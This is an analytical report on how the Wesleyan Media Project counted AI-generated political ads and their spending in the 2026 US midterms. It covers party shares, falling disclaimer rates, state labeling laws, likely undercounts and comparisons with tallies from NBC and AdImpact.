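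The project probably didn't search the two cycles in the same way. It described its AI tracking as new in May 2026, which suggests that its coders weren't routinely looking for AI in 2024. Greenwood gave the 2024 figure without describing the search behind it. The project might have gone back through old ads with its 2026 method, or added up the few cases that people had noticed at the time, which would have missed more.

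The project's 2024 data also left out most streaming ads, so the project could easily have missed an AI ad that ran only on streaming services. In 2026, it had streaming data from AdImpact, along with the firm's reports of specific ads that used AI.

There were also fewer disclaimers to find in 2024. Tuquero (2024) reported in *‘Not the AI election’* that sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and that many of them required disclaimers on synthetic media near an election. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI in political ads. The same ad could have run without a label in 2024 and with one in 2026 only because the law had changed.

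These differences make the exact multiple almost meaningless because the 2024 figure is so small. If the project had missed a single 2024 ad that cost $620,000, about the average in October 2026, the 2024 total would have been at most $670,000, and spending in 2026 would have been a little over 200 times higher instead of 2,700 times.

The increase itself is much harder to dismiss. Just after the 2024 election, Tuquero wrote about why AI had not defined that campaign, so the project wasn't alone in seeing little of it then. A general rise in campaign spending can't account for the change either, since MediaPost reported that political television spending through mid-October was up only 30 percent from 2024.

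The rise in spending on AI ads would also remain large even if the 2024 figure was far too low. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump and Harris Even in TV Ad Spots This Past Week* (2024) put television and radio advertising in federal and governor's races at nearly $4.5 billion for that cycle, not counting digital ads. The known AI ads came to about one dollar in every 90,000 of that total. If the project's search missed 99 percent of the spending on AI ads in 2024, the true figure would have been as much as $5 million, and the $137 million it found by October 2026 would still be at least 27 times that amount.

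## Who paid for the counted ads, what did they show, and how many were labeled?

In all three counts, Republican candidates and the groups that back them paid for most of the AI ads on the list. The table shows each side's share of the ads, with the approximate number in parentheses, and its share of the estimated spending.

| | May 28 | September 4 | October 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | 70% (23) | 80% (131) | 81% (178) |
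| Ads from Democratic or liberal sponsors | 18% (6) | 11% (18) | 12% (26) |
| Ads from other sponsors | 12% (4) | 9% (15) | 7% (16) |
| Republican share of spending | no figure | 83% | 88% |
| Democratic share of spending | no figure | 14% | 12% at most |

The other sponsors include independent candidates and groups that advertise on an issue instead of for a party. Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat who ran for mayor of New York City as an independent in 2025, might belong with them, but it isn't clear that the project's list includes mayoral races. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* mentions the criticism of Cuomo's AI ads about Zohran Mamdani, who won the race.

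The rise from 70 to 80 percent is less dramatic than it looks, because the May list was so short that replacing three ads from other sponsors with Republican ones would have brought the share to 79 percent. The Wesleyan Media Project also changed its wording slightly, from "conservative or Republican sponsors" in May to Republican candidates and "pro-Republican groups" in September. A conservative group's immigration ad that named no candidate might have counted as conservative in May and as an issue ad in September. That would have lowered the Republican share in September, so the change in wording probably doesn't explain the rise.

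The Republican share of spending kept growing after September. Rogelberg and EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) both put it at 88 percent in October, or about $121 million. The headline of Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) gives a similar figure, $120 million. These articles all rely on the project's count, so their agreement suggests they reported it correctly but doesn't independently confirm the count.

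In September, Republican sponsors had accounted for about $66 million, so they were responsible for roughly $54 million of the $57 million added by October 11. Democratic ads had cost more on average in September, at about $620,000 each compared with $510,000 for Republican ads. But there were only 18 Democratic ads, so one or two expensive ones could explain the higher average.

Republicans also outspent Democrats on ads of all kinds in the fall, but by much less than on AI ads. In Senate races between September 28 and October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project counted $267 million in pro-Republican spending and $196 million in pro-Democratic spending, a Republican share of 58 percent. If spending on AI ads had followed the same split, Republicans would have spent about $79 million on them, not $121 million. Democrats had outspent Republicans in some earlier races. Tom Steyer, a Democrat running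 for governor of California, spent almost $30 million on ads in two weeks of May.

Republicans accounted for 81 percent of the ads but 88 percent of the spending. Higher airtime prices may explain part of that difference, since Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more. But in those two weeks of Senate races, Republicans accounted for 58 percent of spending and 54 percent of broadcast airings, so the effect was probably small. Republican sponsors most likely ran their AI ads more often or in more expensive markets.

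By October, AI ads had run in 34 states, according to Greenwood. That averages six or seven ads per state, but they were probably spread very unevenly, since reporters described at least eight AI ads about a single Senate candidate in Texas. The other 16 states also had elections, at least for the House. Some may have had no AI ads, and others may have had ads that nobody recognized as AI-generated.

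### What the ads showed

The May and September releases don't separate the list's deepfakes from its milder uses of AI, or its attack ads from those that promote a candidate. They identify only one ad on the list, the Maine ad with Obama and the cash. Press reports describe the content of other ads well but usually don't establish whether the project counted them.

The essay by the project's three directors, Ridout, Fowler and Franz, had a headline that ended "it's weird," which fairly describes the ads that drew the most coverage. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times article on the October count as saying that AI had let Republicans show their opponents next to polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

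At least eight AI ads attacked James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas. By February, John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, had portrayed him in AI-generated images and videos as a fanged vampire called "Taxula," the Texas Tribune reported. In March, the NRSC released an ad with fake but lifelike footage of Talarico reading old social media posts that he had actually written, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). The ad included the words "AI-generated," The Express Tribune reported in *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

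In June, Citizens for Sanity posted six more ads over several days. Besides the one in which Talarico sang in a dress, they included:

- Talarico as a disheveled street preacher with a sign around his neck that read "God is nonbinary."
- Talarico rolling out a welcome mat at the border for a group of men with tattoos and guns. He had said that the border should have a welcome mat and a lock on the door, but the ad left out the lock.
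- Two women discussing a new language called "Talarico," a joke about his use of the phrase "neighbors with a uterus."

Tuquero found that some of these ads took real remarks out of context and others misstated Talarico's positions. The song, for instance, implied that he wanted to change the gender of people's children, though he had said in an interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. By June 22, the ads had appeared on screens about 1.4 million times on Facebook.

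Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, later released the ad with the Bible and the crayon. It opens with Talarico at a desk, rewriting Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. Rogelberg called the monologue fabricated, while Dale Leal wrote that it quoted Talarico's past statements in an unbelievable setting. Talarico responded that the people behind the ad were "lying about a candidate in this race" and said he had tried to pass a law banning deepfakes.

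Dale Leal describes the Genesis ad as one of the more than 200 in the project's count, which is the clearest statement that any of the Talarico ads were included. The earlier Talarico ads would all qualify if someone paid to run them, since a news report of AI use is enough for an ad to count. Citizens for Sanity paid for its campaign, so at least some of its ads were probably on the list by September, though they came out too late for the May count.

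An ad from a group called The Front Line Action opposed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for Senate in Michigan, using AI-generated scenes with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11." EconoTimes offers the ad as an example alongside the project's figures but doesn't say that it was on the project's list. In a September filing with the Federal Election Commission, the group reported spending $80,000 on media and $12,187.50 on production to oppose El-Sayed, but the filing doesn't identify the ad. If the spending was for this ad, only the $80,000 for media would be relevant to the project's total.

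Some Republican sponsors attacked other Republicans, especially in the primaries. In January, Paxton shared an ad that showed Cornyn, whom he was trying to unseat, dancing with Jasmine Crockett. Cornyn posted a video portraying Wesley Hunt, another rival for the nomination, as a "show dog." Kat Wall, a candidate for the Texas House, put her Republican opponent in a parody with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The Texas Tribune found all three in a review of ads on Facebook and YouTube, but there is no public confirmation that they were on the project's list. If they were, they would count as Republican ads even though they did not hurt any Democrat.

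The best-documented Democratic case, Crockett's February ad, is much milder. It ended with her standing in a huge crowd of supporters, and Google's Gemini indicated that Google's AI had made the image. The image could mislead viewers about how popular Crockett was, but the ad didn't attribute invented words to anyone. Her campaign said the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" but didn't say whether it had used AI. Nobody has reported whether the project listed this ad either.

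Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy distinguish deceptive deepfakes from obviously artificial AI material, which they call "political slopaganda," according to EconoTimes. Talarico singing in a dress is close to the second type. The NRSC ad is harder to classify because a man talking to a camera looks ordinary, but the ad also had a label. The project treats all of these ads alike in its published shares.

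### How many ads had a disclaimer

The share of listed ads with an AI disclaimer fell at each count. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the project's percentages, on the assumption that the project didn't remove or reclassify any ads.

| | May 28 | September 4 | October 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ads with an AI disclaimer | 48% | 31% | 27% |
| Number of ads with a disclaimer | 16 | 51 | 59 or 60 |
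| Labeled ads among those added | | 35 of 131 | 8 or 9 of 56 |
| Labeled share of added ads | | 27% | about 15% |

Only about one in seven of the ads added after September had a disclaimer. The overall labeled share fell only four points because the counts are cumulative, and the October figure still included the 51 labeled ads from September.

Labeled ads made up an even smaller share of spending than of the number of ads. In September, 78 percent of the spending, about $62 million, went to 113 ads without a disclaimer. Those ads averaged about $550,000 each, compared with about $345,000 for labeled ads. The project didn't explain the difference. Sponsors with large budgets may have used AI for minor images in otherwise conventional ads and seen no need to label them. A few very expensive ads could also have raised the average for unlabeled ads.

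The project reports only whether an ad has a disclaimer, though disclaimers vary a lot in how easy they are to notice. Paxton's Genesis ad would count as labeled, but its disclaimer is a line at the bottom of the screen that appears after 20 seconds, so a viewer who stopped watching before then would not see it. In his dancing ad the disclaimer comes at the end, and in Wall's parody the narrator reads it aloud.

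Online platforms also add their own labels. YouTube showed an "altered or synthetic content" notice with the video of Crockett and Trump as babies. The project counted only disclaimers in the ads themselves, so a YouTube viewer might see a notice on an ad that the project recorded as unlabeled.

The May and September releases also don't show how often each party labeled its ads. Reporters chose the examples above, so they aren't a reliable guide to either party's labeling rate. Several of the most notorious Republican deepfakes had labels, but Cornyn's "show dog" video didn't.

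### Did sponsors really stop labeling their ads?

The labeled share could have fallen from 48 to 27 percent even if sponsors hadn't changed their behavior. Ads with disclaimers are the easiest to find, so they tend to make up a large part of any early list. As coders work through the rest, they mostly find unlabeled ads.

In an invented set of 100 AI ads, 20 have labels. A search for disclaimers finds 16 of the 20, and news reports lead to 17 of the 80 unlabeled ads, so 48 percent of the 33 ads on the list are labeled. Over the next few months, coders find another 26 unlabeled ads. The list then has 59 ads, and 27 percent are labeled, just as in October, though the original 100 ads have not changed.

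This probably explains much of the decline over the summer, when the project's coders were catching up and had begun to look for AI visuals other than deepfakes. It's a weaker explanation for the decline in the fall, when the backlog should have been smaller but the labeled share of the added ads still dropped from 27 percent to about 15 percent.

The number of newly labeled ads is another check, because it doesn't depend on how many unlabeled ads the coders find. The project added a labeled ad about every three days over the summer and every four or five days in the fall. If sponsors were labeling as often as before, the pace should have gone up, because campaigns were releasing more ads as the election approached and more of the state labeling laws had come into force for the season. The slowdown suggests a real decline in labeling. But if ten of the summer's 35 labeled ads were older ones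 that the project had missed in May, the two rates would be about the same.

It is easier to establish that few AI ads were labeled than that labeling declined. Labeled ads are more likely to be counted than unlabeled ones, so the true share of AI ads with a disclaimer was probably below 27 percent.

### Did the search favor Republican ads?

The list may also exaggerate the difference between the parties. If Republicans made more deepfakes and Democrats mostly used AI for crowds and scenery, reporters and coders would have noticed a larger share of the Republican ads.

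The October list had nearly seven Republican ads for every Democratic one. For this bias to account for the whole difference, the project would have had to be almost seven times as likely to find a Republican AI ad as a Democratic one. If it were twice as likely, the list would still overstate the gap, and the true ratio would be between three and four to one.

The Republican share rose by ten points between May and September, which is some evidence against a large bias. The project was mainly watching for deepfakes in May and had widened its search by September. If Democrats had been running many AI ads that weren't deepfakes, the coders should have found some of them in the wider search, lowering the Republican share. But the coders could only find visible AI, so they would have missed very subtle uses in both searches.

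Ads with disclaimers would allow a better test, because finding them doesn't depend on how outrageous the pictures are. If Republicans also paid for about 80 percent of the labeled ads, and both parties labeled their ads about equally often, that would suggest the search didn't cause the imbalance. The project has recorded each ad's sponsor and disclaimer, so it could publish this comparison without new coding.

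An American Association of Political Consultants survey also found more AI use among Republicans, but the gap was much smaller than in the project's counts. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones said they used AI daily, a ratio of about 1.3 to one. Many Democratic consultants evidently use AI for other work but not in their ads, or use it in ads in ways the project doesn't detect.

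A few prolific sponsors may also have had a large effect on the Republican share of ads. Citizens for Sanity made six AI ads, and Axios reported that the NRSC had made more than half a dozen about Democrats, including one in the style of a video game. If all of those were on the October list, these two organizations would have made about half as many ads as all the Democratic sponsors combined. The Republican share therefore doesn't measure how many Republican campaigns used AI.

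### Why did Republicans run more AI ads?

Ridout's explanation to Rogelberg was that Republicans view the technology more favorably. Campaigns are cautious about new tools because they worry about how their own voters will react. Trump and other Republican leaders have strongly supported building AI infrastructure, so Ridout expects Republican voters to be neutral or positive about AI ads.

The polling only partly supports this. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their area. Republicans were less opposed, but a data center is a different matter from a campaign ad. In the AAPC Foundation survey that Greenwood describes, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. If about half of those voters were Republicans, at most about one in ten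 Republicans could have disagreed. Republican voters may well be more relaxed about AI in general, but that doesn't mean they approve of deepfakes.

The White House may have influenced Republican campaigns more directly. Its digital staff regularly posts AI-generated images that praise Trump and mock his critics. In November 2025, Mike Collins, a Republican running for Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff that showed him supporting a government shutdown and joking that he had only seen a farm on Instagram. Collins defended it by saying, "Our team is doing it just like the White House." Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Tuquero that Trump's use of AI imagery was "a really normalizing force."

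Democrats were more reluctant than Republicans to use AI tools. Axios reported that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and about losing their jobs to AI. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, although it allowed Gemini for coding, data analysis and some other tasks. Larry Huynh, a Democratic strategist, said many Democrats were using AI but that he didn't see "the same level of skepticism on the Republican side."

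Some of the reluctance was tactical. According to Tech Times UK, Democrats were betting that AI ads would hurt the candidates who ran them because voters were worried about fabricated content. Some operatives also warned Axios that a deepfake could make its sponsor look dishonest or annoy people. A 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which Tuquero cites, had found campaigns wary of generative AI for similar reasons. By June, Tuquero saw signs that this was changing.

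Republicans also told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. The lower cost helps explain why a campaign would use AI, but Democrats could have saved the same money. Cost can therefore only explain the difference between the parties alongside another factor, such as Democrats' distrust of the tools.

The project's data rule out the explanation that Republicans ran more AI ads because they ran more ads overall. The data are much less useful for choosing among the other explanations, because they record who paid for an ad but not why the sponsor used AI. If Ridout is right about Republican voters, the difference between the parties should have been largest in the primaries, when candidates mainly have to please their own party. The May list came out in the middle of primary season and had the smallest Republican share of the three lists, but it included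 only 33 ads, so it is weak evidence against his explanation.

A breakdown by type of sponsor would help more in determining whether party rules or voters kept Democrats from using AI. The Democratic National Committee's rules apply to its own staff, not to candidates or outside groups. If such rules were an important obstacle, Democratic outside groups would likely have used AI noticeably more than the party's committees. If Democrats avoided AI mainly because of their voters, both would likely have been cautious.

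The two Democratic motives also affect the count differently. A strategist who distrusts AI will keep it out of an ad altogether, but one who only fears a backlash might still use it to generate a shot of a hospital corridor or a harbor, where nobody is likely to notice. The more common the second attitude was, the more Democratic AI ads the project will have missed, and the more its figures will overstate the difference between the parties.

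## Why do the project's directors say the counts are too low?

In May, when the list had only 33 ads, Michael Franz said in the Wesleyan Media Project's release that the analysis "most certainly understates" spending on AI ads because the federal government and many states don't require sponsors to label them. He said the project could catch obvious deepfakes, but "we miss less obvious uses of AI."

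Franz's argument depends on both parts of that explanation. The project could find AI, even when its use is invisible, by searching for labels if every sponsor had to disclose it, or without labels if viewers could always recognize it.

In September, the Wesleyan Media Project called its count of 164 ads "a minimum" and said it was often hard to be certain whether an ad had used AI tools. Greenwood reported that the project's October analysis described its count of 220 ads as almost certainly too low, for the same reason.

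Ridout's quoted remarks have mostly been about growth. In October, he told Rogelberg that the rise from about zero was "what's really striking." Fowler, Ridout and Franz wrote the Salon essay together. Its subheading, which an editor may have written, blamed "a patchwork of state legislation" for the many AI ads with no disclosure.

### What the law requires

Federal law requires sponsors to identify themselves in political ads, but not to disclose the use of AI. The Express Tribune (2026) found no federal regulation of AI in political messaging and described the state laws as largely untested. According to Axios, Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they won control of Congress in November. A law passed after the election would come too late to help with the 2026 counts.

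Greenwood wrote that 30 states require some disclaimer on AI content in political ads. That count is probably too high, because some states with laws on the subject ban certain deepfakes instead of requiring labels. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* lists laws in 24 states, although it leaves out Texas. In eight of the 24, none of the listed laws was in force when the project's count began in January 2025. Nevada's took effect in January 2026 and Vermont's in March 2026.

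Texas, one of the states with a ban, has a 2019 law that makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, according to Daniel Dale of CNN in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*. The law applies only if the person meant to deceive viewers and to hurt a candidate or influence the result, and the maximum penalty is a year in jail. For the November 3 election, the 30 days began on October 4 and overlapped with only the last eight days of the project's October count. The primary and the runoff had their own 30-day periods, but the ads from the NRSC and Citizens for Sanity fell outside them. The NRSC released its deepfake of Talarico in March, after the primary and well over a month before the runoff, and the Citizens for Sanity ads came out in June, after the runoff.

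Even within those 30 days, the Texas law doesn't require a label. A sponsor might add one to show that it didn't intend to deceive, but it wouldn't need a label or a legal defense for an AI-generated backdrop used honestly.

California comes closer to what the project would need, because its law AB 2355 requires political committees to label ads that AI generated or substantially altered. But AB 2355 is part of the state's Political Reform Act, which governs state and local campaigns, so it doesn't apply to candidates for Congress. Courts have ruled against two broader California laws. In October 2024, a federal court blocked, on First Amendment grounds, a ban on knowingly distributing deceptive AI election content. In August 2025, a court struck down the other law because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what people post.

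Minnesota bans unauthorized deepfakes of candidates if the person spreading them intends to injure the candidate or influence the election. According to WashU Law, the ban applies even to deepfakes that are labeled as such. A sponsor willing to break the law would therefore gain nothing by adding a label, and the label could be used as evidence against the sponsor. Opponents are challenging the ban on First Amendment grounds.

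In none of these three states does the law require a Senate candidate to label an AI-generated hospital corridor.

A labeling law doesn't guarantee labels either. Wisconsin has required an AI disclaimer since March 2024. During that year's campaign, the broadcaster Steve Lavin told PBS Wisconsin that he had not seen or heard any ads with the disclaimer. He suggested that sponsors were either using AI without disclosing it or avoiding AI because of the penalties. A count based on disclaimers would have been far too low in the first case but correct in the second.

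### Why a sponsor might leave the label off

Voters' reactions give sponsors a reason not to disclose their use of AI where the law allows it. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos and showed them to voters. According to FiftyPlusOne, voters distrusted a video significantly more when it had a disclaimer. A campaign that labels an AI-generated street scene may therefore make voters somewhat less trusting of the rest of the ad, including the real parts.

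Only 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic consultants told the AAPC that it would be ethical to produce an entire ad with AI and not disclose it. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68 and 56 percent. Yet in October, nearly three-quarters of the ads on the project's list had no disclaimer. The likelier explanation is that many of those ads used AI for only a few seconds and their makers saw nothing to disclose, though consultants may not be following their own ethics.

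Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Dale in March that campaigns were starting to treat synthetic media as something they could use openly if they told viewers. The NRSC's Talarico ad, which prompted her comment, fits that description, but the falling share of labeled ads in the project's counts does not. Campaigns may be disclosing their use of AI in conspicuous deepfakes, which reporters would expose anyway, but not in other ads.

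The NRSC ad also shows how easy it is to miss a label. The words "AI GENERATED" were in a bottom corner for most of the 85 seconds, but in small, mostly faint type. Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said he didn't notice them when he first looked at the video. A student coder with a long list of ads to watch could easily miss them too.

### AI that leaves no trace

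AI-written scripts are the hardest use of AI to detect, because nobody could identify them from the finished ad. Mike Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, asked in the PBS Wisconsin report how anyone could know for sure that AI had generated a script. Ads with such scripts make the project's count too low only if its definition of an AI-generated ad includes them, and the definition isn't clear on this. If it does include them, the undercount could be very large, since nearly half of the political professionals in the AAPC's survey used AI tools several times a day.

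AI-generated voices clearly belong in the count but are almost as hard to catch. If coders don't know whose voice to expect, they have no reason to suspect that a narrator is synthetic. They are even less likely to suspect a candidate's own voice in the candidate's own ad. A campaign might clone that voice to change a line without booking another recording session. It would have good reason not to say so, because 84 percent of likely voters in the AAPC Foundation's poll said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to imitate its own candidate's voice.

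An editor can also use AI to make small changes to real footage, such as removing a passerby or extending a cloudy sky, and the result may look the same as conventional retouching. The project's definition covers ads that AI "enhanced," so ads with these edits seem to qualify, though few viewers would think of them as AI ads.

Franz was confident in May that the project could catch obvious deepfakes, but some are harder to spot. Farid noticed a slight mismatch between sound and picture in the NRSC video but otherwise called it "hyper-realistic," and he doubted that most people would immediately know it was fake. The project had other ways to learn about that ad because it had a label and drew national coverage. A similar unlabeled fake of a little-known state senator might fool the coders.

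Asking the sponsor doesn't always settle whether an ad used AI, as the questions about Crockett's crowd showed. A university research group can't force a sponsor to answer.

### Ads that nobody checked

The counts also miss AI ads that coders haven't watched yet. Coders are always somewhat behind, though the backlog in May was extreme. The October release came out on the 15th with data through the 11th, so coders had at most five days to watch and code an ad that first ran on October 10. The delay matters most in the final weeks, when campaigns release new ads quickly.

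News reports are unlikely to fill this gap in small races. The archive CSMaP built during the 2024 elections had 71 examples of AI use, many of which had already received national coverage. A state legislative candidate who spends $3,000 on streaming ads may never attract a reporter's attention or appear near the top of a coder's list.

The project never set out to count radio ads or unpaid posts, such as California Governor Gavin Newsom's AI video of Trump in handcuffs, so leaving them out doesn't make its count too low. But both matter for estimating how much AI-generated content voters encountered.

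### Would the missing ads change the number or the dollars?

When the project misses an AI ad, both totals end up too low. Other errors can make a total too high, and some affect only one total.

| | Number of ads | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| The project misses an AI ad | Too low | Too low |
| AdImpact misses some airtime for a listed ad | No effect | Too low |
| The project lists an ad that contains no AI | Too high | Too high |
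| AdImpact misjudges the price of airtime | No effect | Too high or too low |
| The project lists a short cut of an ad separately from the full version | Arguably too high | No effect |

The effect on spending depends on whether the missing ads are cheap or expensive, and there are good reasons to expect either. A reporter or coder is more likely to see an ad that runs thousands of times than one that runs twenty times. Campaigns in obscure races also have less money. Both factors would make the missing ads cheaper than the listed ones.

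On the other hand, wealthy campaigns can hire skilled editors to remove the flaws that reveal AI use. Their most expensive ads may also be fairly conventional, such as a candidate's life story with one AI-generated street scene, and run for weeks without raising suspicion. A shocking deepfake may need much less paid airtime because news outlets spread it for free. In September, the unlabeled ads on the list cost more on average than the labeled ones, which is some evidence that less conspicuous AI ads are expensive. But someone had noticed AI in all of those ads, so they may not resemble the ads that went undetected.

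Total spending on AI ads would be very uncertain even if the number of missing ads were known. Suppose that by October the project had missed as many AI ads as it found, which was 220. If the missing ads cost $100,000 each, they would add $22 million, and the true total would be $159 million. If they cost $1 million each, the true total would be $357 million.

### Is "at least" justified?

The directors are very probably right about the number of ads. "At least 220" is true if the project missed at least as many AI ads as it listed by mistake. About 60 of the 220 had an AI disclaimer, which is rarely wrong. The other 160 or so depended on the judgment of reporters, AdImpact or coders. If one in ten of those judgments was wrong, the list would include about 16 ads with no AI in them, and the project would need to have missed only 16 AI ads across hundreds of races for the claim to hold. A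 cloned voice or an AI-generated picture of a harbor can go unnoticed even when no one makes a mistake, so the project likely missed far more than 16.

The claim about spending is a little weaker because $137 million is a sum of estimates. If AdImpact's prices were 10 percent too high, the listed ads would have cost about $125 million, and it would take about $12 million of missing ads, or about 20 ads of average cost, to make up the difference. There is no evidence that AdImpact's prices are too high, and the firm may have missed some airtime, so advertisers probably spent at least $137 million running ads with some AI content.

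The directors' claim that the counts are too low isn't justified for ads made entirely or mostly by AI, because the $137 million total includes the full airtime cost of ads with a single AI-made picture. If half of that money went to such ads, the known spending on mostly AI-made ads would be only about $68 million. The uncounted ads might raise that figure above $137 million, but many of them probably contain only small amounts of AI too.

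### How large is the gap?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the true figures. The directors say they are higher than the counts, but their statements are as consistent with 250 AI ads as with 2,500.

The project may already have the data for a rough estimate of the total number of unlabeled AI ads. Biologists often estimate the size of an animal population by catching two separate samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The project could do the same with the ads found by reporters and those found by its coders, if the coders worked without knowing what reporters had found. Suppose reporters identified 80 unlabeled AI ads, coders identified 100, and 40 were on both lists. The coders would have caught half of the reporters' ads. If they also caught half of all the unlabeled AI ads, the total would be about 200, compared with the 140 that the two groups found between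 them.

That estimate would probably be too low, because reporters and coders tend to notice the same showy deepfakes. It would also leave out synthetic narrators and other uses that neither group could detect. Still, it would be a better minimum than the list alone.

A confidential survey of sponsors could find undetectable uses of AI. The AAPC already asks consultants how often they use AI at work. It could also ask how many of the ads they made in 2026 contained AI-generated pictures or voices, and roughly how much airtime those ads received. Several consultants may work on the same ad, so the survey would need to avoid double-counting. Consultants who had hidden their use of AI from the public might not admit it, even anonymously.

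Mandatory labels would provide the most direct count if sponsors obeyed the rule. California's labeling law covers its race for governor, on which advertisers spent more than $44 million in two weeks of May. As a partial test, the project could calculate what share of that spending went to ads with the required disclaimer. If it was 5 percent, the same share of the more than $7 billion in national spending would be about $350 million. California may not be typical, however, and Wisconsin's experience in 2024 suggests that sponsors may not comply.

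The best evidence would come from auditing a random sample of ads. Researchers could draw 500 from AdImpact's records and ask the sponsors, in confidence, how they produced each one. Suppose 40 contained AI and only ten of those were on the project's list. The list would then have captured about a quarter of AI ads, so October's count of 220 would imply a true number of around 880. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 550 to 1,550. To estimate the spending the list missed, the researchers would do better to sample expensive ads at a higher rate, since a few of them could account for most of the money.

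Detection software couldn't replace the sponsors' answers in such an audit, because false positives distort the results more when AI ads are rare. If 50 of 1,000 ads contained AI, a detector that caught 80 percent of them would flag 40. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other 950, or about 48 ads, more than half of the ads it flagged would contain no AI.

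## How do the tallies from AdImpact and CNET compare?

The Wesleyan counts can't be compared directly with the tallies from AdImpact and CNET, a technology news site, because neither tally has a total, end date or rule for including ads that its maker or a news report has confirmed. The $187 million that Deck reported in November can't be used as either total, because it isn't clear whose count it was.

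AdImpact's better-known totals cover political ads of every kind, including those not made with AI. In late October, Dale Leal gave the firm's latest estimate as more than $10 billion. The $137 million on the Wesleyan list was about 1.4 percent of that, though AdImpact's figure was more recent.

NBC's small count allows a partial comparison with the Wesleyan list. The Wesleyan figures also give an idea of how much two careful tallies could differ just because they followed different rules.

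### NBC's count of 15 ads

By March 22, NBC had counted at least 15 campaign ads with AI-generated content since November. *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries* (highplainsdem, 2026), a post on the forum Democratic Underground, gives this figure and quotes the opening of NBC's story. The Wesleyan count closest in date came two months later.

| | NBC, March 22 | Wesleyan, May 28 |
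|---|---|---|
| Number of ads | At least 15 | 33 |
| Estimated spending | Not established | $19.7 million |
| Period | Since November 2025 | Since January 2025 |
| Races | Local, state and federal, including school boards | Political ads, with no stated limit on races |
| Media | Not established | Broadcast television, CTV and digital |
| How an ad qualified | AI-generated content; method not established | AI disclaimer, or a report by the news media or AdImpact |

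The Wesleyan list is more than twice as long as NBC's because 20 of its 33 ads premiered in April or May, after NBC's story. The other 13 premiered in the 15 months before that. NBC found at least 15 ads in less than five months, so at least two of them weren't on the Wesleyan list in May. If some of the 13 had stopped running before November, more than two were missing.

The reason for the difference isn't certain. NBC included school board campaigns, which may buy too little advertising for a national tracking firm to notice. It may also have counted videos that nobody paid to run. Or the missing ads may have been ordinary AI ads that the Wesleyan coders hadn't reached, since they had only just started on the backlog. Comparing the two lists ad by ad would show why they differ.

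The Texas Tribune's review of Facebook and YouTube found at least three AI ads in one state before the March primary. That is a lot compared with 13 for the whole country, and it suggests that a close look at one state can find ads that a national search would take longer to find. But the Tribune reviewed what candidates posted online, and some of those videos may never have run as paid ads.

### How different rules change a tally

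A tally limited to ads with AI disclaimers would be much smaller than the Wesleyan count. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project found disclaimers in 31 percent of the ads it listed, and those ads accounted for 22 percent of the spending. Counting only them would have reduced the total from 164 ads and almost $80 million to about 51 ads and $18 million. In October, Rogelberg reported that more than 70 percent of the ads had no disclaimer, so the same rule would have cut the list from 220 ads to about 60.

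Leaving out streaming and online ads would mainly lower the dollar total. In the Wesleyan Media Project's mid-June figures for House, Senate and governor's races, broadcast television accounted for 43 percent of all spending and CTV for 27 percent. If spending on AI ads followed the same pattern, a tally limited to broadcast television would have included about half of October's $137 million, or roughly $70 million. The number of ads might have fallen less, because an ad that ran mostly on streaming would still count if one station had broadcast it.

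Including unpaid online videos would have the opposite effect. Citizens for Sanity posted its six AI ads about Talarico on X, where PolitiFact took screenshots of them. A tally of online posts would include all six, while a tally of paid ads would include at least the one in which he sang, since the group had announced an ad buy for it, and possibly the others if the group also paid to run them.

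Videos by supporters are harder to classify. Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, became better known partly through AI-generated videos of himself and his opponents in scenes inspired by comic books. Fans made many of them, according to FiftyPlusOne, and Pratt shared many on his social media pages. A news site could reasonably include these in a tally of AI campaign videos, but the Wesleyan project would have no reason to list one unless somebody paid to run it as an ad.

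AdImpact and the Wesleyan project also cover different ranges of races. AdImpact's estimate of more than $10 billion for all political advertising and the project's figure of more than $7 billion came out within days of each other. Both rely on AdImpact's data, so most of the gap probably comes from the state, local and ballot measure campaigns that the project leaves out of its main totals. An AdImpact tally of AI ads could be larger than Wesleyan's for the same reason. The project's AI list isn't formally limited to races for Congress and governor, but those are the races it normally follows.

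Two tallies with identical rules would still differ if they ended on different days. Ridout told Dale Leal that the project was adding newly identified AI ads "virtually every day." At the pace of September and early October, a tally that ended ten days before Wesleyan's would have included about 15 fewer ads and $15 million less in spending.

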